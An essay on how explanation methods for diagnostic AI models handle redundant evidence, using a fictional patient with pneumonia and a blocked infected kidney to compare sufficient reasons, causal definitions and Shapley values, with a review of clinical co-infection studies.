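# Redundant evidence in explanations of AI-assisted diagnosis

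## A patient with two infections and an explanation that names one

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes in a patient's record and estimates how likely some disease is. The calculation is usually too large for a doctor to follow, so developers often add an explanation method, which reports the parts of the record the estimate rests on, such as a region of an X-ray or a laboratory value. These methods have difficulty with redundant evidence, where a record contains two separate findings that are each enough to produce the same estimate. If the findings come from two different infections, an explanation that reports only one finding can be accurate about the model and still leave out one of the infections.

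The patient in the following example is fictional, and so are the numbers. Someone arrives at an emergency department with a fever, and a model scores the chance of a serious bacterial infection on a scale from 0 to 1. The record holds a shadow on the chest X-ray, which comes from pneumonia, and infected urine behind a blocked kidney. The score is 0.95. It would be just as high with only one of the two findings in the record:

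| Shadow on the X-ray | Infected urine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.95 |
| present | absent | 0.95 |
| absent | present | 0.95 |
| absent | absent | 0.10 |

The explanation method reports only the shadow. A doctor who acts on that will give antibiotics for pneumonia, which do not relieve a blocked kidney. The infected urine must drain through either a tube that enters the kidney from the back or a stent that runs up from the bladder.

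A cue is a single piece of input that the model can use, here the shadow or the infected urine. A sufficient set is a group of cues that keeps the output the same whatever the other cues are. In this patient, the shadow and the urine are each a sufficient set on their own. A cue is necessary if removing only that cue changes the output. Neither cue is necessary here, because the score falls to 0.10 only when both are gone. An output is overdetermined when two or more separate sufficient sets are present at once, as they are here.

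The same pattern appears in work on simpler classifiers. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) describes a patient, Susan, whom a classifier judges susceptible to a disease. Changing her weight class and blood type together can reverse the judgement, but changing either one alone cannot. A single decision can have more than two sufficient reasons, and sometimes has a very large number of them, according to *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020).

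*Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), a paper on ranking diseases by how well they account for a patient's symptoms, points out that when a symptom has several possible causes, a single disease is rarely necessary for it. The paper instead proposes measuring how many symptoms would remain if every other possible cause were removed. By that measure, the fictional patient's pneumonia and kidney infection both matter, because each would still cause a fever if the other were treated.

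The second cue is redundant for the prediction, since removing it doesn't change the score, but it matters for the treatment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the smallest possible case inside a model, where two components each copy the input and the output switches on if either component is on. Until someone tests the components one at a time, the appropriate report is that either pathway suffices, because picking one would be arbitrary. Although harmless in a textbook circuit, an arbitrary choice in an emergency department may determine which organ gets attention.

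### The argument in four premises

The claim that one-sided explanations can harm patients needs four things to be true of the same patient.

1. Both cues are present in the record, and each suffices for the model's output. This is false if the patient has only one infection, or if the second infection has left no trace in the record. It is also false if the model adds the evidence up, so that losing either cue lowers the score.

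2. The explanation method reports one of the two cues and omits the other. A method that lists both, or that divides the credit between them in a way the reader can see, makes this false.

3. The clinician takes the unreported finding to be absent, or stops looking for it. This is false of a clinician who goes through the record independently, or who reads the explanation as one sufficient reason among possibly several.

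4. The right treatment depends on both findings. This is false when one treatment deals with both infections, and when the second infection would clear up without any.

If all four premises hold, an explanation that is correct about the model contributes to an infection going untreated. If any one fails, the harm does not happen this way, though the patient may still be harmed in another. The premises need different kinds of evidence. Mathematics and experiments can show what explanation methods report, while what clinicians infer is a question for psychology. Radiologists' habit of missing a second abnormality once they have found a first (satisfaction of search) is an obvious parallel, as are language models that miss second diagnoses. Clinical studies partly answer the medical questions of whether patients have two infections at once and whether this matters for treatment.

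### How often two infections occur together

The fullest counts come from Tanzania. *Beyond Malaria* (D'Acremont, Kilowoko and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,005 children who came to two outpatient clinics with a temperature of 38°C or more, and used 25,743 laboratory investigations. A computer algorithm with fixed criteria made the final diagnoses, so no one doctor's habit of settling on a single disease could affect the count. It found more than one condition in 227 children (22.6%). *Causes of fever in Tanzanian adults attending outpatient clinics* (Boillat-Blanco, Mbarack and colleagues, 2021) found almost the same share among feverish adults in Dar es Salaam, where 108 of 519 (21%) had more than one diagnosis, with as many as four in one person.

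These figures do not apply directly to emergency departments elsewhere. The children's study excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving care, and the adult study took place during a dengue outbreak, with HIV in a quarter of its patients. The figures also depend on what counts as a disease. D'Acremont and colleagues detected multiple infections in about two thirds of the children. Because many children carry harmless microbes, the researchers counted a virus from a nose swab as the cause of the fever only if they found no other infectious agent. The share of double diagnoses would have been well above 22.6% under looser criteria, and well below it if the second disease had to be serious.

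The best evidence on two dangerous infections occurring together concerns malaria and invasive bacterial infection, usually bacteria in the blood (bacteraemia). Church and Maitland (2014), in *Invasive bacterial co-infection in African children with Plasmodium falciparum malaria*, gathered ten studies of 7,208 children with severe malaria, of whom 461 (6.4%) also had an invasive bacterial infection. The rate ranged from under 5% to 16% across the studies, partly because they defined severe malaria differently. Wilairatana, Mala and colleagues (2022), in *The Prevalence of Malaria and Bacteremia Co-Infections among Febrile Patients*, pooled more studies covering a wider range of patients. They estimated that 7.6% of patients with malaria had bacteraemia, and that 1.9% of all patients with fever had both infections.

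Wilairatana and colleagues conclude that malaria patients appear to be at greater risk of bacteraemia, but their odds ratio of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.94) means that bacteraemia was less common among feverish patients with malaria than among those without it. In hospital studies, Church and Maitland also found that bacteraemia was less common in patients with malaria (5.6%) than in those without it (7.8%).

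At least part of this is probably due to who comes to a clinic. Suppose one villager in ten has malaria, one in ten has bacteraemia, the two are unrelated, and nothing else causes fever. Among feverish villagers with malaria, one in ten has bacteraemia. All feverish villagers without malaria have bacteraemia, since nothing else could have caused their fever. Malaria then looks protective even though it has no effect on bacteraemia. Data from whole populations suggest that malaria makes bacterial infection more likely. Church and Maitland recount that around Kilifi in Kenya, over about a decade, hospital admissions for malaria fell from 28.5 to 3.45 per 1,000 child-years and bacteraemia fell from 2.59 to 1.45 per 1,000. Better health care in general could have lowered both, so this isn't conclusive either.

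The selection effect bears on the third premise. A doctor who finds malaria in a feverish child has some reason to think a second infection less likely than before, because the fever no longer needs another explanation. But the figures do not support concluding that a second infection is absent, since about one in fifteen of these children has one.

Other groups of diseases hardly ever overlap. In *A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis*, a paper from the mid-1980s, Schwartz, Baron and Clarke (2013) describe an early diagnostic program. They write that people commonly have two or more diseases at once, and that treating one while ignoring the other can have serious consequences. But they built their program on the assumption that no patient has more than one of its six candidate diseases, because they judged it extremely unlikely that two acute diseases from so small a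 group would occur together. That may well be reasonable for appendicitis and the diseases that resemble it, but it would be a poor assumption for a model that scores serious bacterial infection of any kind in anyone with a fever.

### How often the second infection goes unrecognised

Autopsies are the most direct way to see what doctors missed. Platt, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *Pulmonary Co-Infections Detected Premortem Underestimate Postmortem Findings*, studied 55 people who died with COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic. Pathologists checked every lung lobe for acute bronchopneumonia, a pattern that the virus alone does not produce, and found such a co-infection in 36 of the 55 (65%). Two team members also applied standard clinical criteria to the medical charts and found that only 15 patients (27%) had met them while alive.

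Only 11 patients appear in both groups, so the clinical criteria missed 25 of the 36 co-infections and flagged four patients whose lungs showed none. The criteria start from a new shadow on a chest image, but COVID-19 had already caused one in 52 of the 55 patients, including all 25 missed cases. A finding that one disease fully accounts for gives very little information about a second, and this was true long before anyone applied explanation methods to such findings.

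The 65% applies to this autopsy series, not to COVID-19 patients in general. The series included whichever bodies came to the participating institutions for autopsy, none of the patients had been vaccinated, and there was no control group. Platt and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of autopsies that reported bacterial co-infection in 200 of 621 cases (32%), although few of the underlying studies had set out to look for it. They also cite a figure of about 2% among patients arriving at hospital. An autopsy also can't settle whether the virus or the bacteria killed the patient. The miss rate, about seven in ten, generalizes best, but it measures how often a set of criteria applied to charts afterwards missed a co-infection. The treating doctors may have suspected more co-infections than the criteria captured, since 23 of the 25 patients with a missed co-infection received at least some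 antibiotic.

When a second infection is missed in a patient diagnosed with malaria, the error often starts with a positive malaria test. *Frequency of Severe Malaria and Invasive Bacterial Infections among Children* reports that the rapid malaria test was positive in 30 of 63 children admitted to a rural hospital in Burkina Faso with bacteraemia. Microscopy found parasites in only 7 of the 63. Rapid tests can stay positive for weeks after an infection has gone, so many of those 30 children probably had bacteraemia but no longer had malaria. A nurse who stopped at the positive test would have treated them for the wrong disease. Many hospitals also cannot test for bacteraemia. *Management of severe paediatric malaria in resource-limited settings* attributes its under-recognition in African children with severe malaria largely to scarce and poorly maintained microbiology services.

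Unlike the fictional patient, someone with an infected, blocked kidney can have a clean result from an ordinary urine sample, because the blockage separates the infected urine from the bladder. *Pyonephrosis* (Latcu, Novacescu and colleagues, 2026), a review of kidneys that have filled with pus behind an obstruction, describes a study of 73 patients with obstructing stones. Urine from above the stone grew bacteria in 58.9% of them, and a midstream sample did in 28.8%. Across several small series, tests of bladder urine missed the organism in a third to two thirds of patients, and doctors mostly rely on ultrasound or CT to recognise the condition. When the urine cue is missing from the record, the first premise fails. The patient is in just as much danger, but the testing is at fault, and no explanation of the model's output could have corrected that.

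None of these studies involved a diagnostic model. They show that, even without one, clinicians miss a second infection in enough patients to cause concern. They did not test whether an explanation that names only one infection makes these misses more frequent.

### When a missed infection does harm

Missing the second infection often does no harm. Of the 105 Tanzanian children with malaria, 54 had another illness at the same time. In 31 of those 54, this included an infection of the upper airways, usually a cold or bronchitis, and most such infections are viral and pass without treatment. Pneumonia, typhoid, urinary infection, infected skin and bacteraemia accounted for 18 diagnoses, and D'Acremont and colleagues think that many of the pneumonias were viral too. But antimalarial drugs do not treat typhoid, and one of the four children who died in the study had both typhoid and malaria.

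A patient can also escape harm if one treatment covers both infections, or if doctors treat both by default. In the COVID-19 autopsy series, 14 of the 25 patients with a missed lung co-infection were already receiving a combination of antibiotics suitable for hospital-acquired pneumonia, so the missing diagnosis would have changed little about their choice of drugs. The other 11 were not receiving such a combination. At the time of Church and Maitland's review, guidelines for severe malaria recommended antibiotics alongside antimalarials for every child, and under that policy the fourth premise is false.

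The policy has drawbacks. *Bacteraemia, Malaria, and Case Fatality Among Children Hospitalized With Fever* reports that doctors in Dar es Salaam gave antibiotics on admission to 79% of 2,226 children, and that 12% of those treated had a positive blood culture. It is unclear how many of the others needed the drugs, because blood cultures miss many bacterial infections, including most pneumonias, and the doctors gave the antibiotics before anyone took the blood. Even with such broad prescribing, 35 of the 236 children with bacteraemia (15%) received no antibiotic on admission. Church and Maitland warn that indiscriminate use would be expensive and could add to resistance. The standard drugs also may not work. They cite a study in which almost half of the bacteria were resistant to the antibiotics that the World Health Organization most commonly recommended for use before test results arrive.

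Missing a second infection is likely to cause harm when that infection is serious and needs treatment that the first does not. Five of the COVID-19 patients had fungi invading their lungs that nobody identified before they died. Three were receiving antifungal drugs because doctors had found fungus elsewhere in their bodies. The other two received no antifungal drugs, and antibacterial drugs do not kill fungi.

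Children with severe malaria die more often if they also have a bacterial infection. Church and Maitland count 81 deaths among 336 such children (24.1%), against 585 among 5,760 with malaria alone (10.2%). In one Kenyan study the rates were 33% and 10%, and in Mozambique 22% and 4%, while studies in Malawi and the Gambia found no relationship. One Tanzanian study attributed about a third of all deaths from severe malaria to bacteraemia. These figures compare children with and without a second infection, rather than children whose infections were recognised and missed, so they give an upper limit on the benefit of better recognition but do not measure the benefit itself.

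The case uses a kidney so that the fictional patient's two treatments differ in kind. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) observes that emergency physicians look for proximal causes that they can modify, and a blockage is among the most modifiable. Latcu and colleagues explain that antibiotics alone fail because they cannot sterilise the kidney's collecting system, which is closed, under pressure and poorly supplied with blood. European and American guidelines both strongly recommend urgent drainage.

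The evidence for that recommendation is observational, and no randomised trial has compared drainage with leaving the kidney blocked. *Time to Decompression in Obstructive Urosepsis from Ureteral Calculi* (Benea, Porav-Hodade and colleagues, 2025) reviews this evidence. In a cohort of 1,712 American inpatients with sepsis and a stone in the ureter, 19.2% of those without drainage died, against 8.8% of those with it. Some of the gap may reflect patients who were too ill for the procedure or died before they could have it. An analysis of 311,100 American patients avoided this problem by comparing earlier with later drainage. Waiting two days or more was associated with 29% higher odds of death in hospital after adjustment (95% confidence interval 3% to 63%). The effect is modest and uncertain, but it is an average that includes many patients with milder infections than the one in the example.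 In severe cases, according to Latcu and colleagues, an undrained kidney can lead to septic shock within hours.

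## Sufficient, necessary and complete reasons for a prediction

The argument's first premise is that each of the two cues is enough for the model's output. This is a claim about the model as a function that turns every possible record into a score, however it works internally. Anyone who can run the model on altered copies of a record can check which cues the score depends on.

### Sufficient sets and necessary cues

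A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller group taken from it is also sufficient. We count only minimal sets, because otherwise the shadow together with the patient's shoe size would count as another sufficient set. An output is overdetermined if the record contains at least two minimal sufficient sets, even if those sets share cues.

The fictional patient has two minimal sufficient sets, one containing only the shadow and the other only the urine. They are minimal because the empty set is not sufficient, since the score is 0.10 with neither cue. A necessary cue must belong to every sufficient set, because a set without it would hold the output steady while that cue changed. The two sets share no cue, so no cue is necessary.

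Sufficient sets can also overlap without any cue being necessary. Suppose an alarm sounds when at least two of three cues are present, and a patient has all three. Each pair of cues is a minimal sufficient set, and any two pairs share a cue, but the alarm still sounds if any single cue is removed.

Few real models would give exactly 0.95 in three different situations. Many add up the evidence from each cue, so whether the first premise holds depends on which output the doctor acts on. In one such model, each cue multiplies the odds of infection by 171. One cue raises the score from 0.10 to 0.95, and two raise it to 0.9997. Losing one of the two cues lowers the score by about 0.05, so neither cue suffices for the exact score. But if the hospital's alarm sounds at 0.5, each cue suffices for the alarm.

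*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the same kind of plateau inside neural networks, where two components each raise a third close to its maximum and together raise it only slightly further. A researcher who switches the components off one at a time sees two small effects and may discard both components because their effects fall below a cut-off. Mueller also thinks that causes in a neural network more often add up than duplicate each other, and wrote that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination inside a large language model. This is a reason not to assume that the first premise holds for a particular model without testing it.

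### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* calls a minimal sufficient set a "sufficient reason" and defines the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the fictional patient, the complete reason is "shadow or infected urine".

Their worked example shows how easy it is to miss a sufficient reason. A classifier answers yes if (X and Z) or (Y and not Z), so its answer depends on X when Z is true and on Y when Z is false. It receives an input in which X, Y and Z are all true. One sufficient reason is X and Z, which satisfies the first half of the formula whatever Y is. The other is X and Y, because when both are true the answer is yes whether or not Z is true. Y and Z are not sufficient, because the answer becomes no if X is false.

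The complete reason is therefore (X and Z) or (X and Y), which simplifies to X and (Y or Z). X is necessary, but only one of Y and Z is needed. The combination of X and Y does not appear in the classifier's formula, and an algorithm that works from a shortened list of the classifier's rules can overlook it.

*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) gives a medical example of the same form, in which the complete reason for one patient's diagnosis is high blood pressure together with either a normal heart rate or a finding labelled CT. An explanation that reported only the blood pressure and the heart rate would be correct but would omit the CT finding. The complete reason mentions only values that this patient has, so it does not show that a high heart rate would have led to the same diagnosis as a normal one.

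Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. Under their rule, one can't say that the fictional patient's alarm sounded because of the shadow, but one can say that it would have sounded even if the X-ray had been clear, because of the urine. The second statement would help the doctor much more, since it mentions the infection that needs draining.

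### Necessary reasons

Switching off an overdetermined alarm requires breaking every sufficient set. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) call a group of cues that does this, and from which no cue can be dropped, a "necessary reason". The name is slightly confusing because a necessary reason can consist entirely of cues that are not individually necessary. The fictional patient has one necessary reason, the shadow and the urine together.

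| | Fictional patient | (X and Z) or (Y and not Z), all three true |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {shadow}, {urine} | {X, Z}, {X, Y} |
| Complete reason | shadow or urine | X and (Y or Z) |
| Necessary cues | none | X |
| Necessary reasons | {shadow, urine} | {X}, {Y, Z} |

If every cue is either present or absent, changing all the cues in a necessary reason is guaranteed to change the decision. If cues can take more than two values, the decision may change for only some of the new values. Darwiche and Ji give the example of a university applicant rejected with a medium grade average and a failed essay. Passing the essay with a high average would reverse the rejection, but passing it with a low average would not, even though both cues would have changed. The same could happen with a laboratory value that can be low, normal or high.

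Tests that change one cue at a time cannot find necessary reasons with more than one member. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, use the formula (x or y) and z, with all three true. Changing x or y alone makes no difference, but changing both reverses the result. If z stands for the fever, x for the shadow and y for the infected urine, the formula describes the fictional patient, with the fever included. Someone who tested x and y separately could conclude that the model ignores both infections.

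### Why the "but for" test fails

Philosophers and lawyers have faced the same difficulty for much longer. Under the usual legal test of causation, the "but for" test, a defendant's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so removing just one would not have prevented the fire, and by this test neither caused it. Applied to a model's output, the test is the same as the definition of a necessary cue, and it implies that neither the shadow nor the urine caused the alarm.

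Halpern and Pearl fix this by running the test in an altered situation. In *Causes and Explanations*, two lit matches burn down a forest, and either would have been enough. If the second match had stayed unlit, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. Similarly, if the patient's urine had been clean, the alarm would have depended on the shadow, so the shadow is a cause, and so is the urine.

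This needs limits, or it would count events that had no effect as causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern later proposed a stricter definition, in which one may hold other facts fixed as they actually were but may not change them. Under this definition, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not, because the bottle would survive without Suzy's throw if one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it.

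When two cues each suffice, the stricter version gives a slightly different answer from the original. If the urine result is held at its actual value, the score stays at 0.95 whatever happens to the shadow, so the shadow is not a cause by itself. The cause is the shadow and the urine result together, and each is part of it. Halpern considers this an advantage because it distinguishes a fire that needed only one of its two sources from a fire that needed both, where each source would be a cause by itself.

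*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) assigns each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. For the patient, N is 1 because removing the urine makes the shadow decisive, and vice versa, so each has responsibility 1/2. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same figure for the forest fire under the stricter definition.

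A responsibility below 1 is a useful warning that something else can support the output, because the output would stay the same if this cue alone were removed. The number does not identify the other cue. Nor does a responsibility of one half mean that the shadow contributes half of the score, since removing the shadow alone does not lower the score.

Woydt and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the output to change, miss overdetermination because they rely on "but for" reasoning. That seems too broad. A search that changes one cue at a time does miss it, but a search that can change several at once will find that the output changes only if both the shadow and the urine finding are removed. An explanation based on that search would mention both infections.

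Which findings count as causes also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the diagnostic model is a short checklist that checks the X-ray first, raises the alarm if there is a shadow, and checks the urine result only if there isn't. Its scores match the fictional patient's table. Halpern analyses a forest fire with this structure by adding a variable that is true only if the match fell and no lightning struck. The lightning is then the only cause under every version of the definition. By the same analysis, the shadow alone caused the checklist's alarm, since the program never checked the urine result.

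The urine is still a minimal sufficient set, because sufficiency depends only on the checklist's inputs and outputs. An explanation that reported only the shadow would correctly describe how the checklist ran, but it would omit a finding that could have raised the alarm by itself. Halpern regards this dependence on the variables as a strength, because someone who includes a variable for how the fire started presumably cares how it started. A doctor deciding whether to drain a kidney cares which infections are present, whatever order a program checks them in.

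### Three kinds of redundancy

It is natural to call the urine result redundant, but the word covers several situations that carry very different risks.

Two cues can be redundant because either one suffices for the model's output, which is called overdetermination and is a property of the model. They can also be redundant because they carry the same information, which is a fact about the patients and their records. For example, a hospital may store both an X-ray image and the radiologist's written description of the same shadow. The two nearly always occur together because both come from one pneumonia.

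Correlation and sufficiency do not imply each other. The image and the written description are correlated, but a model could ignore the description or require both before raising an alarm. The shadow and the infected urine are each sufficient, but they come from different organs, and there is no particular reason to expect them together. Among feverish patients, one may make the other somewhat less likely, because either is enough to explain the fever.

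It can be hard to tell from data which of the two situations holds. Mueller imagines a language model with one component that detects words about geography and another that detects words about politics, both of which help the model name countries. On a narrow set of questions, the components may seem to have the same effect, although they detect different things. More varied questions would make the difference visible. A hospital that tests its model only on patients who have both an image and a description has the same problem.

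The urine result is also redundant in the sense that the prediction does not need it, even though choosing the treatment does. If a second function gave the right treatment for each record, removing the urine result would change that function's output but not the score.

| Cue missing from an explanation that reports the shadow | Does the alarm depend on it? | Does the treatment depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
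| The radiologist's written description of the shadow | no | no |
| Infected urine behind a blocked kidney | no | yes |

In both rows, the explanation omits a finding that the model did not need. Overdetermination makes both omissions possible, but only omitting the urine finding is dangerous, because the two findings in that row call for different treatments. The score behaves identically in both rows, so no test of it can tell them apart. Telling them apart requires medical knowledge of which treatment each finding calls for.

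The harm also depends on which cue the explanation leaves out. If it had reported the urine and omitted the shadow, the doctor would have drained the kidney and prescribed antibiotics, and the antibiotics might by chance have worked against the pneumonia too.

Much of the problem comes from the model's label, "serious bacterial infection", which groups together diseases that need different treatments. Once one infection is certain, evidence of a second adds nothing to a prediction of the group. If the model gave separate scores for pneumonia and for an infected, blocked kidney, the shadow would probably be necessary for the pneumonia score and the urine for the kidney score.

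### Complete for the model and complete for the record

An explanation is complete for the model if it reports every minimal sufficient set that the model would respond to. It is complete for the record if it reports all the evidence in the patient's record, whether or not the model uses it. The two differ for a model that, unlike the original, never learned to use the urine result, perhaps because its developers trained it at a hospital where urine results usually arrived too late.

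| Shadow on the X-ray | Infected urine | Original model | Model that ignores urine |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| present | absent | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| absent | present | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| absent | absent | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both models give the fictional patient 0.95. Suppose the explanation for each reports only the shadow. For the original model, this is a one-cause explanation, because it leaves out a sufficient set. For the model that ignores urine, it is complete, since the shadow is the only minimal sufficient set. Even Darwiche and Hirth would allow the word "because" here. The patient has a blocked kidney in both cases, but neither explanation includes it.

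The doctor sees the same words on the screen in both cases and cannot tell which model produced them. A better explanation method could reveal the urine finding as a reason for the original model's output, but no method could do this for the other model, because its output does not depend on that finding. Someone would have to retrain the other model, or a person or a separate program would have to read the record.

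A complete explanation of a model's prediction can also contain things that no doctor would count as evidence. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a research group on causality in healthcare AI, shows a brain scan that a model correctly classified as cancer. The explanation method traced the result to the patient's eyeball instead of the tumour, so a complete explanation would have to include the eyeball.

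Completeness for the record is limited too, because the record contains only what somebody measured. Gaps in the record also complicate completeness for the model. *ReasonX* (2026) points out that sufficient reasons make sense for a fully specified input, but a partly specified input may lead to different predictions depending on the missing values.

### Whether a true explanation of the model is enough

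A developer could accept all of this and still defend the explanation that reports only the shadow. The shadow is sufficient for the score, so the explanation is true. It also describes the model, and doesn't imply that the patient's kidneys are healthy. CHAI says more generally that explainable AI "explains the model, not the world". It expects that clinicians, who are used to nuance, can judge how useful explanations are once they understand the danger.

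The explanation is true of the original model if it means that the shadow is enough for this score. If it means that the score is high because of the shadow, it is false by Darwiche and Hirth's rule, though Halpern's analysis would support it for the checklist. A highlighted patch on an X-ray could be read either way.

The main reply is that clinicians ask for an explanation to learn about the patient, not the software. CHAI itself describes the temptation to read an explanation as a claim about the patient. When a model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the explanation method picks out low blood pressure, the clinician naturally concludes that sepsis has made the patient's blood pressure fall.

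*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) measures an explanation by how much it improves the listener's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors who see only the alarm find the blocked kidney in eight out of ten patients who have one, and that doctors who also see the explanation "shadow on the X-ray" find it in six. If finding the kidney is worth 1 and missing it 0, the explanation scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, even though it is true.

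The caveat that explanations describe only the model does not fully protect the doctor. Suppose a doctor understands the caveat and knows that the original model uses urine results. The explanation mentions only the shadow, so the doctor infers that the urine result did not support the alarm and must have been normal. The doctor has mistaken one sufficient set for all of the model's reasons. This is a mistake about the model, so preventing it would require a different caveat, that other findings in the record might support the same score.

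The reply does not make the explanation false, and it has little force for an engineer who only wants to know whether the model responds to shadows. Nor is it a reason to require an explanation method to report evidence that the model never used. Beckers (2022) argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that explanations meant to guide action need a causal model of the world as well as the predictive model. In one of his examples, everyone with a safety deposit box gets a loan, because people with large savings tend to rent one. A predictive model might well rely on the box, but renting one would not help an applicant. By the same argument, a doctor could not learn what to treat from even a complete list of a diagnostic model's reasons.

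Whether doctors do worse with a one-cause explanation is an empirical question. The figures of eight and six out of ten only illustrate how such a result would affect the argument. If doctors read the whole record whatever the explanation includes, the third premise is false and the developer's defence succeeds in practice.

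## What common explanation methods report when either cue suffices

The second premise is that the explanation method reports only one of the two cues. Some widely used methods do this for the fictional patient. Others credit both cues equally, and a few credit neither. The outcome also depends on how many cues fit on the screen and how large a score change must be for the method to count it.

The original model can be compared with two variants. One raises the score only when both cues are present, and the other treats the shadow as slightly stronger evidence than the urine.

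| Shadow on the X-ray | Infected urine | Original: either suffices | Variant: needs both | Variant: shadow stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| present | absent | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| absent | present | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| absent | absent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### Changing one cue at a time

The simplest method removes a cue, runs the model again and measures how far the score falls. For the original model, it gives 0 for each cue, because neither is necessary. If the model needs both cues, the method works well, because removing either one lowers the score by 0.85.

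The third model gives a more misleading result. Removing the shadow lowers the score by 0.06 and removing the urine lowers it by 0.01, so the shadow looks six times as important, even though the urine alone would have produced a score of 0.90.

Gradient methods measure how much the score changes when a cue gets very slightly stronger or weaker. They are popular for images because one backward pass through a neural network gives a value for every pixel. Suppose each cue has a strength from 0 to 1, and the score is 0.10 plus 0.85 times the sum of the two strengths, capped at 0.95. The score reaches the cap when the sum is 1. The patient's two cues sum to 2, so a tiny change in either has no effect and both gradients are 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the same problem, called saturation, in a small network with two inputs.

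Many models level off gradually instead of reaching a hard cap. In the additive model described earlier, where each cue multiplies the odds of infection by 171, the gradient for the shadow is about 150 times smaller when the patient also has infected urine than when the urine is clean, though it doesn't reach zero.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value avoids these zeros by averaging a cue's contribution over every order in which the cues could be added. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used it to explain single predictions, with random sampling to keep the calculation manageable. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) placed six existing methods in one class and proposed SHAP, now one of the most widely used explanation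 methods.

With n cues, the Shapley value of cue i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every group of the other cues, |S| is the number of cues in the group, and v(S) is the score when only those cues are present. Two cues have only two possible orders, and each counts for half. If the shadow comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.95, a gain of 0.85. If it comes second, the score is already 0.95 and it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore (0.85 + 0)/2 = 0.425, and the urine's is the same. Together they account for the full rise of 0.85.

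If the model needs both cues, the first cue added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.85, so the average for each is again 0.425. The Shapley values are therefore the same whether either cue is enough on its own or both are needed.

The two models differ in their interaction, which is the joint effect of the cues minus the sum of their separate effects. In the original model, the interaction is 0.85 − (0.85 + 0.85) = −0.85. In the model that needs both cues, it is 0.85 − (0 + 0) = +0.85. With two cues, a Shapley value is a cue's separate effect plus half the interaction, so each cue gets 0.85 − 0.425 = 0.425 in the original model and 0 + 0.425 = 0.425 in the other. An ordinary SHAP chart shows only this total.

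Other work reaches the same result in different ways. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) considers two identical AI models. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although either could do the whole job without the other. *MinShap* (2026), which is about selecting features for a model, separates contribution from redundancy and notes that a redundant feature can have a positive Shapley value. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) show that a Shapley value measures how much a cue adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random group of cues. This average does not show which groups were already sufficient.

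In more complicated models, a cue that belongs to a sufficient set can even have a Shapley value of zero. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a classifier with four yes-or-no features and an input for which its answer is 0. Features 1 and 2 form a minimal sufficient set for that answer. The classifier's truth table also contains a second one, features 2 and 4. Feature 3 belongs to neither. The Shapley values are:

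| Feature | In a minimal sufficient set? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −0.125 |
| 2 | yes | −0.333 |
| 3 | no | 0.083 |
| 4 | yes | 0 |

A Shapley value is negative when the feature pushes the answer towards 0. Feature 4's value is exactly zero because its effects cancel. Adding it after feature 2 makes an answer of 0 certain, while adding it after feature 1 makes that answer less likely. Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values give misleading information about importance. That follows if importance means belonging to some minimal sufficient set, which is what matters for the fictional patient. A developer who wants to know a feature's average effect would have less reason to object to Shapley values.

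### What counts as an absent cue

These calculations treat an absent cue as a normal result, such as a clear X-ray. Other versions of the Shapley value replace it with results from other patients, and only some of these versions preserve the correlations between cues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says this is often the most consequential choice in the method and recommends that every paper state which version it computes.

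The choice of version can make one sufficient cue look like two. Suppose the starting score is still 0.10 and the model reads the X-ray image but never the radiologist's written description, which always agrees with the image. A version that changes each cue independently gives the image 0.85 and the description 0. A version that preserves correlations assumes an image with a shadow whenever the description mentions one, so the description alone appears to raise the score to 0.95. The image and the description then each receive 0.425, as the patient's two infections did.

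The independent version runs the model on records that never occur, such as an image with a shadow paired with a report of clear lungs, and the model's output on such records may mean little. It is still the better choice for the narrow question of which cues a model responds to, because it doesn't credit a cue that the model never uses.

### Linear approximations

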